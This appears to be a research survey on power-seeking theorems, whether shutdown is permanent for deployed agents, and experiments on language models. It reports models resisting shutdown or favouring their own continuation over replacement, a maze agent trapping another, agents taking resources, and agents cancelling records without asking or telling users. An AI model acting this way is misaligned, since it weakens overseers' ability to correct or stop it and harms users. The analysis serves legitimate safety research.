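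When the agents were far-sighted, A could also use the rule to trap H. One corridor in the maze is a dead end, and A had its highest POWER when H was inside and A was close enough to shut it in. H had very little POWER in those positions. A probably gains because its rewards depend on where H is, so confining H gives A more control over both their positions. When Harris and Suo varied the discount rate, signs of this blocking appeared quite abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

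The corridor also shows how another agent can undermine the bound on moves that can be undone. Alone in the maze, an agent can always walk out of a dead end, but with A nearby, it can do so only if A lets it. Similar situations are common in an office. For example, an agent that moves its files to a colleague's server can move them back only while the colleague lets it keep its access.

Harris and Suo say their conclusions come from examples rather than a systematic investigation, and that real rewards are usually sparser than uniform draws. The correlations also don't measure how much POWER H loses in total. They are good evidence that competition can arise without opposed goals, but much weaker evidence about how often it does.

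In a separate line of work on games, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* builds on a proof that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where one player's gain is the others' loss. A player's POWER is the highest average payoff it could get if everyone else kept their current strategies. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a point if the coins match while the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player already gets the point and the second could get it by switching, so each has POWER 1 and the total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can average more than ½, so the total falls to 1, the number of points available. In general, the players' total POWER is never less than the total payoff available, and equals it only when everyone is playing a best response.

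Some of a player's POWER is therefore only the chance to exploit other players' mistakes, and it disappears as they improve. A partial result from the same project suggests that POWER isn't scarce when all players receive the same payoff, and the project's members hypothesised that scarcity depends on how well the players' goals agree. In most workplaces, goals fall somewhere between full agreement and full conflict. Two agents that share a fixed computing budget compete for computing hours, but both may gain from a working server.

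The distribution of power matters even when agents share a goal. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training cooperative agents only for task reward can concentrate power, so that one agent's failure or ill intent could ruin the result for all of them. They propose penalising this concentration. Companies that deploy teams of agents have a related problem, because checking each agent separately may not reveal how the team behaves. In 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog reported that teams of agents find more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents do, even when every member has had alignment training. This finding is about conduct, and a team can behave worse without any member gaining POWER, but it is still a reason not to treat the other agents in a company as a fixed and harmless part of the environment.

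### Taking resources, buying them and paying for them

An older model, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), directly addresses when an agent will take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent puts there, and an action may use up resources or produce more. The agent can then allocate the resulting resources to any region. Resources can represent energy and matter, as well as technology, which lets the agent turn some resources into others.

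Only the final state matters, and the agent's utility is a sum over n regions:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The model has no discounting and does not average over possible goals. Its central notion is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that never leaves the agent with fewer resources than it put in and at some point leaves it with more. The example given is solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it.

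Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, meaning that Uᵢ is the same whatever happens there. Let u be the most utility it can get from all the other regions without resources from outside them. If a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere worth more than u, then *every* optimal strategy gathers resources in region i. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region if the plan is worth more than u + Δ, where Δ is the largest difference the region's state can make to its utility. If the extra resources have no use, the indifferent agent may still gather them, since it loses nothing by doing so, but it doesn't have to.

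In their toy "Bit Universe", each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants 1s. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Suppose its home region has four 0s and a neighbouring region, which it doesn't care about, has four bits of any kind. Using only its home region, it can burn two bits to flip the other two, ending with two 1s. If it burns the neighbour's four bits instead, it ends with four. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when there are at least as many 0s elsewhere as bits in the region the agent doesn't care about, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's bits or all but one. An agent that does care about the region still turns its bits into 1s or burns them, so an occupant who wanted to keep the old pattern is no better off.

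These results don't depend on counting goals, so Thorstad's objection about rearranged rewards doesn't apply to them. They require a goal that more resources would help the agent achieve, and a region that yields more resources than the agent must use to get them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that Earth meets the second requirement for a powerful enough agent. More plentiful resources in space wouldn't protect people, since the agent could collect both, and a square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day.

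In the model, an agent can gather resources by buying them, and it trades for as long as trade brings in more than force. If the neighbour in the Bit Universe could supply one unit of energy per step, net of what it charged, an agent that needed ten units would get more by buying for ten steps than by burning four bits at once. Other writers, such as Waser and Hall, had argued that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal, so capable machines would behave well. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. In the model, once the agent no longer needs a supplier but can still use more energy, nothing stops it from burning the supplier's bits too.

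Retaliation changes more, because the model rules it out. Each region's state changes only in response to what the agent does in that region, so a neighbour can't respond to a theft by damaging the agent's home. Suppose the neighbour could destroy three of the agent's four home bits, and did so whenever the agent burned any of the neighbour's bits. An agent that stole would end with at most one 1, compared with two for an agent that left the neighbour alone. Stealing would yield as much energy as before, but it would no longer be optimal.

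The model can represent a deposit. If the agent must commit ten units to operate in a region and forfeits them for taking five, then taking the five isn't a cheap lunch, and the theorems no longer imply that the agent will do it. The model can also represent a licence, as a resource that certain actions require. But writing the rule into the list of available actions assumes perfect enforcement. If the agent can break the rule and only risks a penalty, its choice depends on the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty, as at the console.

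Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model covers other agents only if the agent can predict the results of its actions in the regions those agents occupy, and they leave competition between similarly powerful agents to future work. How much this limitation matters depends on who controls the agent's existing resources. If a company owns an agent's computing time, credentials and budget, it can withdraw all three when the agent steals something in any region, so the model's assumption that regions are separate is badly wrong for that agent. The assumption becomes more accurate if the agent acquires money, copies of its credentials or computing time that the company can't reach.

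## Is shutdown a dead end for a deployed agent?

The best-known conclusion of the power-seeking theorems, that most goals favour avoiding shutdown, assumes that an agent can never leave the shutdown state. It combines this assumption with Corollary 6.14, by which, for any given state, most reward functions favour settling in a different one. Turner and colleagues say only that models of an agent's task "often" represent shutdown this way. But if a company withdraws a deployed agent's computing time and credentials because the agent stole something, it can give them back a week later. People use "shutdown" for at least five things that can happen to a deployed language model, and each has a different graph of states and transitions.

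### Five events and their graphs

| Event | What the agent can do afterwards | Does Corollary 6.14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Nothing more in that session, whichever path it took | Not if all endings are one state; if they differ, it applies to each ending separately |
| Someone stops the process but keeps its records | Carry on after a restart | No, because the agent can't stay off for ever |
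| Someone revokes a permission | Act, with fewer options | Not to the revocation, because the agent keeps running |
| A new version replaces the agent | Nothing, while its successor acts | Only if the successor keeps the world in one fixed state |
| Someone deletes every copy of the weights | Nothing, ever | Yes, if a running agent could otherwise settle somewhere for good |

(The weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Whoever has them can run the model.)

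When every path leads to the same end state, the agent has only one long-run pattern, so the corollary, which needs at least two, does not apply. If the end state records what the agent left behind, as Pac-Man's "game over" screen does, there are many possible end states. For any given end state, most goals then favour a different one, but that is no reason for the agent to avoid end states altogether.

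Whether a stopped agent can resume depends on where its records are stored. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service for hosting agents. In its first design, the program that ran the agent, the agent's files and the session log shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. If the container failed, the session was lost. The later design stores the log outside the container. After a crash, a new copy of the program reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event, so the crash interrupts the session instead of ending it. The agent doesn't restart itself, though, so it can resume only as long as someone else maintains the system that restarts it.

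Revoking a permission moves the agent to a smaller part of the graph. If the agent's goal doesn't depend on whether it has the permission, and nobody reacts to the agent having it, then losing it never helps the agent, because the agent could have left it unused.

A company can also retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Only the loss of the last copy matches the terminal state in the theorems. Even then, the corollary applies only if the agent could otherwise stay in a running state forever, which a hosted model can't do if its company will eventually retire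 it.

### What a chance of restart is worth

Take the earlier example of two rooms with doors that open both ways, where a patient agent has a POWER of about 0.80 in every state. Now add an off state, whose reward comes from the same uniform distribution as the others. An overseer switches the agent off once. At each later step, the overseer restarts it at the start state with probability p, with its goal unchanged. Until then the agent makes no choices and collects the off state's reward, so

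V(off) = R(off) + γ[p V*(start) + (1 − p) V(off)].

Solving for V(off) gives

V(off) = (R(off) + γp V*(start)) / (1 − γ + γp).

Putting this into the definition of POWER, and using the fact that every reward averages ½, gives a weighted average:

POWER(off) = (1 − w) × ½ + w × POWER(start), where w = γp / (1 − γ + γp).

The weight w rises with both p and γ. It reaches one-half when γp = 1 − γ, which is when the average wait for a restart is about as long as the agent's horizon.

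| Chance of restart per step | POWER when off, γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If an agent that is off has a fixed chance p above zero of being restarted at each step, the gap between off and running disappears as γ approaches 1. Even if p is one in a million, a perfectly patient agent does as well after a shutdown as if it had never stopped. This is a problem for the shutdown argument, which relies on the same limit.

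Real agents aren't perfectly patient, so they still lose some reward by being off. The average loss in total discounted reward approaches 0.3/p, or about 30 units when the average wait for a restart is 100 steps. An agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses about 3,000 units if nobody ever restarts it. It therefore has some reason to avoid a temporary shutdown, but only about a hundredth as much as it has to avoid a permanent one.

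The result depends on a restart always remaining possible. Suppose that at each step the company restarts the agent with probability p and deletes the stored session with probability a. The agent then eventually returns with probability p/(p + a). If a is a tenth of p, about 9 per cent of the original gap remains even for a very patient agent. If a equals p, half of it remains.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a later theorem by Krakovna and Kramár that also depends on shutdown being permanent. In the theorem, an agent in an unfamiliar situation can shut down or move to other states that it never visited in training. Any goal that favours shutting down can be turned into one that favours staying on, if the agent is patient enough, by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state to which the agent can keep returning. The swap works because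 an agent that has shut down receives only the shutdown state's reward from then on. If somebody restarts the agent, it can still collect the other reward, so a very patient agent loses little by shutting down first.

Thorstad himself objects to another assumption, that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. He thinks a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one.

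### Goals that end with the session

The calculation assumes that the restarted agent can go on pursuing the same goal. Suppose instead that the goal is to answer one customer's question in one conversation. If the company stops the agent and restarts it for another customer, nothing in the new conversation counts towards that goal. Only resuming the original conversation is a return, so p is zero however often the company restarts the agent for other customers.

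A stop is then permanent, but it may not take much away. Suppose every session ends after T steps, all endings count as the same state, and the agent collects reward only during the session. If someone stops it with k steps left, its POWER falls by at most

(c − b)(1 − γᵏ),

where b and c are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With 50 steps left, the limit is 39 per cent of the reward range at γ = 0.99 and 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.9999. In the two-room example, the average loss in total reward is about 0.3 for each remaining step, or 15 units, and it doesn't grow with the horizon as it does when the alternative is to run for ever.

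If the agent has time to reach any of the four running states, most goals still favour using that time, just as most favoured staying out of the locked room. A fixed end limits only how much the agent would give up to avoid being stopped early.

The limit does not hold if the goal concerns what remains after the session ends. Suppose an agent is repairing a program, and ten final versions are still possible, including the present one. Stopping now makes the present version final. If the ten versions have different values, nine in ten of the ways to assign those values to the versions favour continuing, and the difference may matter for as long as people use the program. Nearly all the value can depend on a single remaining step if that step submits the repair. But once the agent has submitted the best version it can produce, this goal gives it no reason to keep running.

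Designers can also try to remove the incentive to avoid shutdown by changing what the agent prefers. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues train small agents in grid worlds to have preferences only between histories of the same length. Ideally, such an agent ends up with each available length equally often and collects as many coins as it can in the time it gets. In Thorstad's example, pressing a button extends the game from two steps to five. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, but the specially trained agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps offer a thousand coins. Thorstad thinks this gives up a lot for safety, since a longer run is often worth having.

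### Memory files, long tasks and copies

The end of a session is a less natural end to an agent's work than it used to be. Anthropic, quoted in VentureBeat, describes the problem with long-running agents as that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". The usual remedy is to keep written notes. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the agent can ask for a fresh start in the middle of a task. The system then clears the conversation and rebuilds it from the standing instructions, the original question and the agent's saved memory, and the agent continues the task.

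In graph terms, the memory is part of the state. A new session with the old memory continues in the same part of the graph, while one without it starts somewhere else. Killing the process may therefore matter far less than deleting the small text file that holds the memory. A new session also rarely resumes in exactly the same state. Anthropic notes that summarising or trimming an agent's working text involves irreversible decisions about what to keep, unless the system stores the full record elsewhere.

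The possible loss from an early stop grows with the length of the task, because k is the number of steps left in the whole task. With 10,000 steps left, the loss in the two-room example is up to 3,000 units instead of 15. A task such as keeping a website running has no last step, so the session limit gives no protection if the task passes from each session to the next.

Copies have the opposite effect if they share a goal. If ten copies divide up a job and someone stops one, the other nine can take over its share, and the job takes about 11 per cent longer. The state must then include how many copies are running, and only the state with none running could be a dead end. Copies that each serve a different customer don't help one another in this way. One decision, such as retiring the model, can also stop all the copies at once.

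### When the goal outlasts the session

Someone who worries about shutdown could accept all of this but object that it leaves out capable agents that might have goals reaching beyond any session, such as making a company profitable for decades. *The Veto Variable* argues that such a goal has to persist to succeed. If achieving it takes continued operation, a shutdown before it is complete makes success less likely. This follows from the goal itself, without averaging over random goals. For such an agent, the end of a session is a dead end unless another session takes up the goal.

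The reply is sound for the agents it describes, but it also means that replacement can be worse for them than a pause. The patient agent in the two-room example loses about 30 units in a 100-step pause. With replacement it can lose much more or nothing, depending on the successor's goal. Suppose the successor moves to whichever of the four running states best serves its own goal and stays there. If it has the same goal as the old agent, that goal does as well as before, at 0.80 per step. If its goal is unrelated, the average falls to 0.50, the same as being off forever. If its goal is the exact opposite, the average is 0.20, so being off would be better for the old agent's goal.

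When the successor has the same goal with probability m and an unrelated one otherwise, the average is 0.50 + 0.30m. The agents in the theorems are already optimal, so no successor can improve on them, but a real agent can gain from being replaced by a more capable successor with the same goal. As with permissions that depend on an agent's goal, the counting argument doesn't apply here, because rearranging the agent's rewards would also change a successor that shares them.

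Preserved weights help such an agent only if somebody is likely to use them. Anthropic's commitment to store retired models makes a restart possible, but Anthropic hasn't promised to run them, so p could be tiny. Under the restart formula, preservation closes most of the gap only if the average wait is short compared with the agent's horizon. The model might also be given different tasks when it is restarted, or be restarted too late to achieve its old goal.

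*The Veto Variable* limits its argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and think they can learn nothing from human intervention. Thorstad's objection starts from this restriction. He compares an AI agent with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when he asks. An agent that cares about people's wishes may take a shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would do harm, and may also value complying with it. Its state description then has to distinguish stopping on request from ignoring the request, which a diagram with a single "off" state doesn't do.

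### Whether current models have such goals

There is little evidence that language models have lasting goals. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that they take their objectives from the latest prompt and don't reliably carry commitments from one turn to the next. If so, a restarted model has no old goal to return to unless its instructions or memory supply one. But this describes chatbots in general, and an agent that reads its goal from a memory file at the start of every session could behave as if the goal were its own.

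Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted six kinds of stop request into recorded software tasks and gave seven current models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8, 1.4 and 3.6 per cent of cases on three sets of tasks. Their reasons included doubt that the request was genuine and, often, unfinished work. On all three sets, the rate was lowest when the request was a notice that the task had been cancelled. We would expect this of an agent that cares about its current task, since cancellation leaves it nothing to finish. An agent that wanted to keep running for some longer-term purpose would have less reason to treat cancellation differently.

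Thorstad reports a similar finding about an earlier experiment in which some models resisted shutdown. When other researchers made the instructions clearer, the resistance disappeared in the three leading models they tested. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that the shutdown would erase them and replace them with a more capable system.

Other results look more like concern about replacement. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence in fictional test scenarios, especially if its successor wouldn't share its values. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered both as the system in use and as the proposed replacement, with the same performance figures. Thirteen models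 favoured whichever system they were playing more than 40 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 3.5 per cent of the time, which may partly reflect a readiness to give way to any rival. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned (further trained) version of the old system lowered the rate of self-favouring answers by 9 points in one version of a Qwen model and by 17 in another.

That last result fits the calculation for replacement, in which the agent loses nothing if its successor has the same goal. But the main result is as much evidence against a lasting goal as for one. The same model defended whichever system's role the prompt gave it, old or new, so the prompt determined what it defended.

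None of these tests would reliably detect a goal that a model learned in training but did not reveal. Biyani and colleagues say their results cover only goals given in a model's instructions, and they suggest repeating the test on models deliberately trained to have bad goals.

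## Do trained agents behave as the structure of their environment would predict?

Shutdown tests examine trained models, but the original power-seeking theorems don't cover training. Turner and colleagues prove results about optimal policies and say they expect later work to extend the theory to "learned, real-world policies". The results don't automatically extend to trained agents, because the structure of an environment affects behaviour only if the agent responds to it. For example, a program that always presses the same key will do so whatever the structure of its environment.

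### Agents that a change of setting can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimal agent with any procedure that takes a parameter θ and returns the probability of each outcome. The parameter can be a reward function, but it can also be a setting that has nothing to do with reward. They call a procedure retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if there are n ways of rearranging θ that meet three conditions:

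- Whenever θ makes A more likely than B, each rearrangement makes B more likely than A.
- Each rearranged θ is still one of the parameters under consideration.
- No two of these rearrangements produce the same θ, even when they start from different ones.

Each parameter that favours A yields n that favour B, and the third condition prevents double counting. So in every family of rearranged parameters, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. The scaling result about copies of options is a special case.

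One of their examples is a procedure that takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the fruit otherwise. It sends him to the fruit for five of the six numbers, although it has no goal and plans nothing.

The parameter can also be the reward that developers use in training, and the outcome can be what the trained agent later does. Retargetability is then a property of the training process, and power-seeking a property of the agent it produces. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early deep-learning algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, whichever items earn points. Swapping the point values of a key and a sword can't send it elsewhere, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that remembers how to get back to places it has found, can probably be redirected by changing which items earn points.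 The game's state graph is the same for both algorithms, but only Go-Explore can use the larger part of it, which lies beyond the first room.

Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. That is plausible for ordinary tasks, but developers also train agents to refuse some tasks. Suppose the parameter for the agent that found an administrator's key is an instruction naming one of the server's six configurations. Four of these are available only through the console, so an agent that does whatever it is told uses the key for those four. An equally capable agent that has learned never to use a key it wasn't given uses it for none. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't cover agents that can't be redirected. But a deployed agent's refusal might not hold in situations unlike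 those in training.

### Goals that fit the training record

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals that training could have produced. They assume the agent learns some reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training are optimal.

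One example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. Everything the agent did during training fit either of two goals, getting the coin or reaching the end. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

In their theorem, discussed earlier in connection with restarts, the agent chooses between shutting down and moving to other states it never visited in training. No reward is negative, and the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Let x be a state the agent can reach and keep returning to, and let V be the discounted number of visits it can make to x, counting a visit on the next step as 1.

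1. The rewards of unvisited states had no effect on training, so swapping two of them gives another goal that fits the training record.
2. If a goal strictly favours shutdown, the reward for shutdown must be greater than V times the reward at x.
3. If V is greater than 1, shutdown therefore has a higher reward than x. After a swap of the two, the agent can collect the higher reward V times at x or the lower one once by shutting down, so it stays on.
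4. If n states qualify as x, there are n different swaps, and at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals rate staying on at least as highly as shutting down.

More states qualify as the agent becomes more patient. If the agent can stay in x once it arrives, a state one step away qualifies at any discount rate γ above zero, a state three steps away at γ above about 0.62, and a state ten steps away at γ above about 0.82. With nine qualifying states, the guaranteed share is 90 per cent.

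The proof is easier because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. In the original theorems, an agent that is off collects that reward at every step. Suppose the shutdown reward is 1, and the agent can be in x only every other step, for a reward of 0.9. If the two rewards were swapped, the agent would still shut down, because 0.9 at every step is better than 1 at every other step.

Step 1 also requires that the new states be out of reach during training. If the agent could have reached x by an action it never took, raising the reward at x could make that action the best one, and the swapped goal would no longer fit what the agent did.

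Krakovna and Kramar can treat the 90 per cent as a probability only if training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal, which is the assumption Thorstad disputed. They list it among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax. The assumption is hard to believe for a language model. If the state is the transcript, every new conversation consists of states the model has never visited, so the theorem's condition about new situations almost always holds. But a goal picked at random from the compatible set could then assign any values to the states in a new customer's conversation, and the agent would have no tendency to answer the customer's question. Language models do answer new questions, so training must strongly favour some compatible goals over others. If states are broader categories, such as "a customer wants a refund", most new conversations lead back to familiar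 states and the theorem doesn't cover them.

The CoinRun agent is also evidence against a random choice of goal, since both goals fitted its training and it behaved as though it had learned one in particular. It didn't learn the one its developers wanted, so training can be strongly biased toward a goal without that goal being a good one.

### Could the agent easily have had other goals?

Thorstad calls facts about rearranged goals "motivationally inert". In his example, suppose he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the values would make him a robber. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 possible arrangements. The share of arrangements that favour a crime rises from a half to three-quarters, but he is no more likely to commit one.

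He reads the theorems as supporting a forecast only if a small change in the agent's design or training could have given it the rearranged values. Turner and colleagues don't model training.

To put his objection in numbers, take a goal that favours shutdown and the nine swapped versions of it that favour staying on. If training is w times as likely to produce the shutdown goal as each of the others, the chance that the agent avoids shutdown is 9/(9 + w).

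| How strongly training favours the shutdown goal (w) | Chance that the agent stays on |
|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | 90% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 100 | 8% |

The theorem gives the 9 but no information about w. The 9 also depends on the state description, so it is not a fixed measure of how hard the developers' job is.

Thorstad's evidence that training favours acceptable goals includes a conversation with GPT-4o. He told the model to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. The model said it would not and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that a badly worded goal needn't lead a language model to a monstrous plan, but weaker evidence about what an agent does with real tools, because the model only had to answer a question.

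One reply is that training may favour dangerous goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), an agent with a misaligned goal could behave well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would then earn high reward, which would strengthen the goal that led it to behave well. Thorstad's objection to counting goals doesn't apply to this argument, because it doesn't count them. But the argument works only if the agent has already acquired a far-reaching misaligned goal and understands its own training.

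*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) takes a position between these two. It expects that agents that plan strategically towards problematic objectives will, by default, have incentives to seek power. But it allows that training such agents not to seek power may not be very hard if developers actively try, which no one was doing when humans evolved.

All these arguments add assumptions about training, which makes their conclusions less general. Tarsney points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a result with substantial assumptions about an agent's goals gives only limited support to instrumental convergence in Bostrom's sense, which is supposed to hold for a wide range of goals. A forecast about one company's model doesn't need that generality, but the original argument for worrying about AI systems of any design depends on it.

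### When reward isn't the agent's goal

Turner disowned his post on the scaling result for a different reason, which he explains in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward changes an agent by strengthening the computations that led to the rewarded action. Suppose a button delivers reward. The agent will seize it for the sake of reward only if training has already strengthened thoughts about getting reward. Otherwise, it may understand what the button does and still leave it alone. The original theorems describe the optimal policy for the reward function, which may therefore be quite different from the policy that training produces.

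The essay makes an exception for some learning algorithms, which mathematicians have proved eventually reach an optimal policy. These proofs generally require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. An agent on a live system can't do that if some actions are irreversible, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The power-seeking theorems get their force from irreversible actions, and those same actions prevent the learning that would guarantee an optimal agent.

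The objection is serious for the 2021 theorems, at least as predictions about trained agents, but less serious for the 2022 version. The counting proofs need only a number for each outcome, and these numbers could come from a goal the agent has learned instead of from its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that they use "reward function" loosely, and cite Turner's essay. They speculate that a highly capable agent may pursue internal goals, and that changing the reward in training would change those goals. If so, developers could redirect the agent by changing the reward, even if the agent never thinks about reward.

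Researchers can test that claim by changing the reward, training again and seeing whether the agent ends up somewhere else. Developers see this on a small scale whenever they reward shorter answers and get them. But this is far from showing that swapping the rewards for two distant outcomes would make a large model pursue one instead of the other, which the theorem requires. Thorstad's objection still applies, because learned goals are no more likely than rewards to be spread evenly over all their rearrangements.

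### Agents that know an action can be undone

One experiment comes close to changing the structure of the environment. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when the records contain two under that name. An agent should then ask which one the user means. The description of the cancelling tool normally says the action is permanent. For 13 older models, the researchers also ran a version in which the description says the action can be undone at any time, and added a tool for restoring the record.

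They ran each model 80 times in each situation. In one, the user asks for an unambiguous cancellation and then for Sophia Silva's, and the search lists both of her reservations. Four models went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when they could undo the action. In another, the search returns only the first match and is described as doing so. Three models went ahead 29 to 38 points more often when they could undo the action.

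These counts understate the effect, because many of the models took the action nearly every time even when it was permanent. In the first situation, only nine of the 13 models had room to rise by 21 points. In the second, nine already acted in at least 94 per cent of runs, which left four with room for a large increase, and three of those showed one.

The result fits the earlier point that a mistake does little harm if the agent can undo it. But undoing it helps the user only if somebody knows this is needed. In a third situation, the search results listed one reservation but gave a total of two. Of the 12 models that acted, 11 told the user about the other reservation in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Each run ended with the agent's final message, so the user had no chance to object.

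This experiment tests caution with a user's records, which has little to do with power-seeking. Cancelling the wrong flight barely changes what the agent can do next, so its POWER is about the same whether or not it can restore the booking. The experiment also changed two things at once, by adding both a transition to the state graph and a sentence describing it to the models.

The same study also shows how much one sentence in a tool's description can affect what models do. Two versions of the search tool returned only the first match, but only one version's description mentioned this. The table shows how often newer models acted when two records matched.

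| Model | Limit not mentioned | Limit mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 68% |

The tool worked identically in both columns. Among 36 older models, the same sentence raised the rate of acting by over 10 points in 11 and lowered it by that much in only two. A change in wording can therefore have as large an effect as the restore tool did, in either direction. So we can't tell from the increases of 21 to 44 points whether the models worked out what the restore tool made possible or became less careful once the word "permanent" was gone.

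Zhao and colleagues also prove that any agent must act without asking equally often in two situations if everything it is allowed to read gives the same results in both. The same reasoning applies to hidden differences in reversibility. If one hosting company secretly keeps deleted data for 48 hours and another doesn't, an agent that sees identical tools and documents will delete data equally often at both. The agent can respond only to the state graph it has evidence of, even though the real graph determines what happens after it acts.

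Whether an agent looks for that evidence can depend on how much it reasons. When the search reported a second reservation without showing it, the open model gpt-oss-120b looked at the second record in 8 per cent of runs at low reasoning effort, 79 per cent at medium and 95 per cent at high. It went ahead in 95, 14 and 3 per cent of runs respectively. When there was only one matching record, it went ahead in at least 96 per cent of runs. The model and the records were the same throughout, so the difference came from how the model used the records, much as with DQN and Go-Explore.

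### Instrumental answers over the course of training

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) ask whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined towards instrumental goals. They tested 16 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. The model learned first by imitating example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which a program checked its solutions to problems such as mathematics and coding.

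Each version answered the same 76 prompts from the InstrumentalEval benchmark, which cover subjects such as evading shutdown, hacking, self-replication and deceiving people. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained reasoning in favour of such behaviour.

| Stage of training | Instrumental answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 of 76 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After preference pairs | 29 of 76 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
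| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 of 76 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Final version | 9 of 76 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a fall, but the evidence for a rise during reinforcement learning is weak. Ten of the 16 additional answers at the peak had appeared before that stage began, and the other six are well within the uncertainty for 76 prompts. The peak is also the highest result among 13 intermediate versions, so chance probably accounts for some of its height.

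The evidence for the fall is stronger. Between the first version and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental answers and three started to. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2 per cent of the time if changes in both directions were equally likely. In a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the share of instrumental answers fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent between the same two stages.

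The absolute figures depend heavily on the judge. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final version's answers but on only 55 per cent at the peak, little better than chance. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). The model reasons before it answers, so if later versions reason for longer, some of the decline could come from unfinished answers.

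The study is evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning steadily makes a model more favourable to instrumental goals. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on narrow problems with checkable answers may concentrate the model's behaviour on solving them without creating pressure to seek power more broadly. The power-seeking theorems concern actions in an environment where some moves leave more options open than others. The model in this study had no tools, and nothing it wrote could open or close options, so the findings don't conflict with the theorems. The researchers also kept the prompts fixed and varied the training, so the results can't show how a model responds to the structure of an environment.

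### A test that changes only reversibility

A direct test would keep the task and wording fixed and change only whether the agent can undo its choice. Suppose an agent has to keep a website running for 100 steps. At one point it can finish a repair quickly by transferring its administrator rights to another account, or keep the rights and do the repair more slowly. It can reclaim the rights afterwards in only half of the runs.

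The agent's behaviour can differ only if it has some way to find out whether the transfer is permanent. Researchers could let it try the transfer once on a practice copy of the server, with the same tools and instructions in every run. They could separately vary whether the documentation calls the transfer permanent. Comparing all four combinations would show whether the agent responds to what it saw happen on the practice copy or to the word "permanent" in the documentation.

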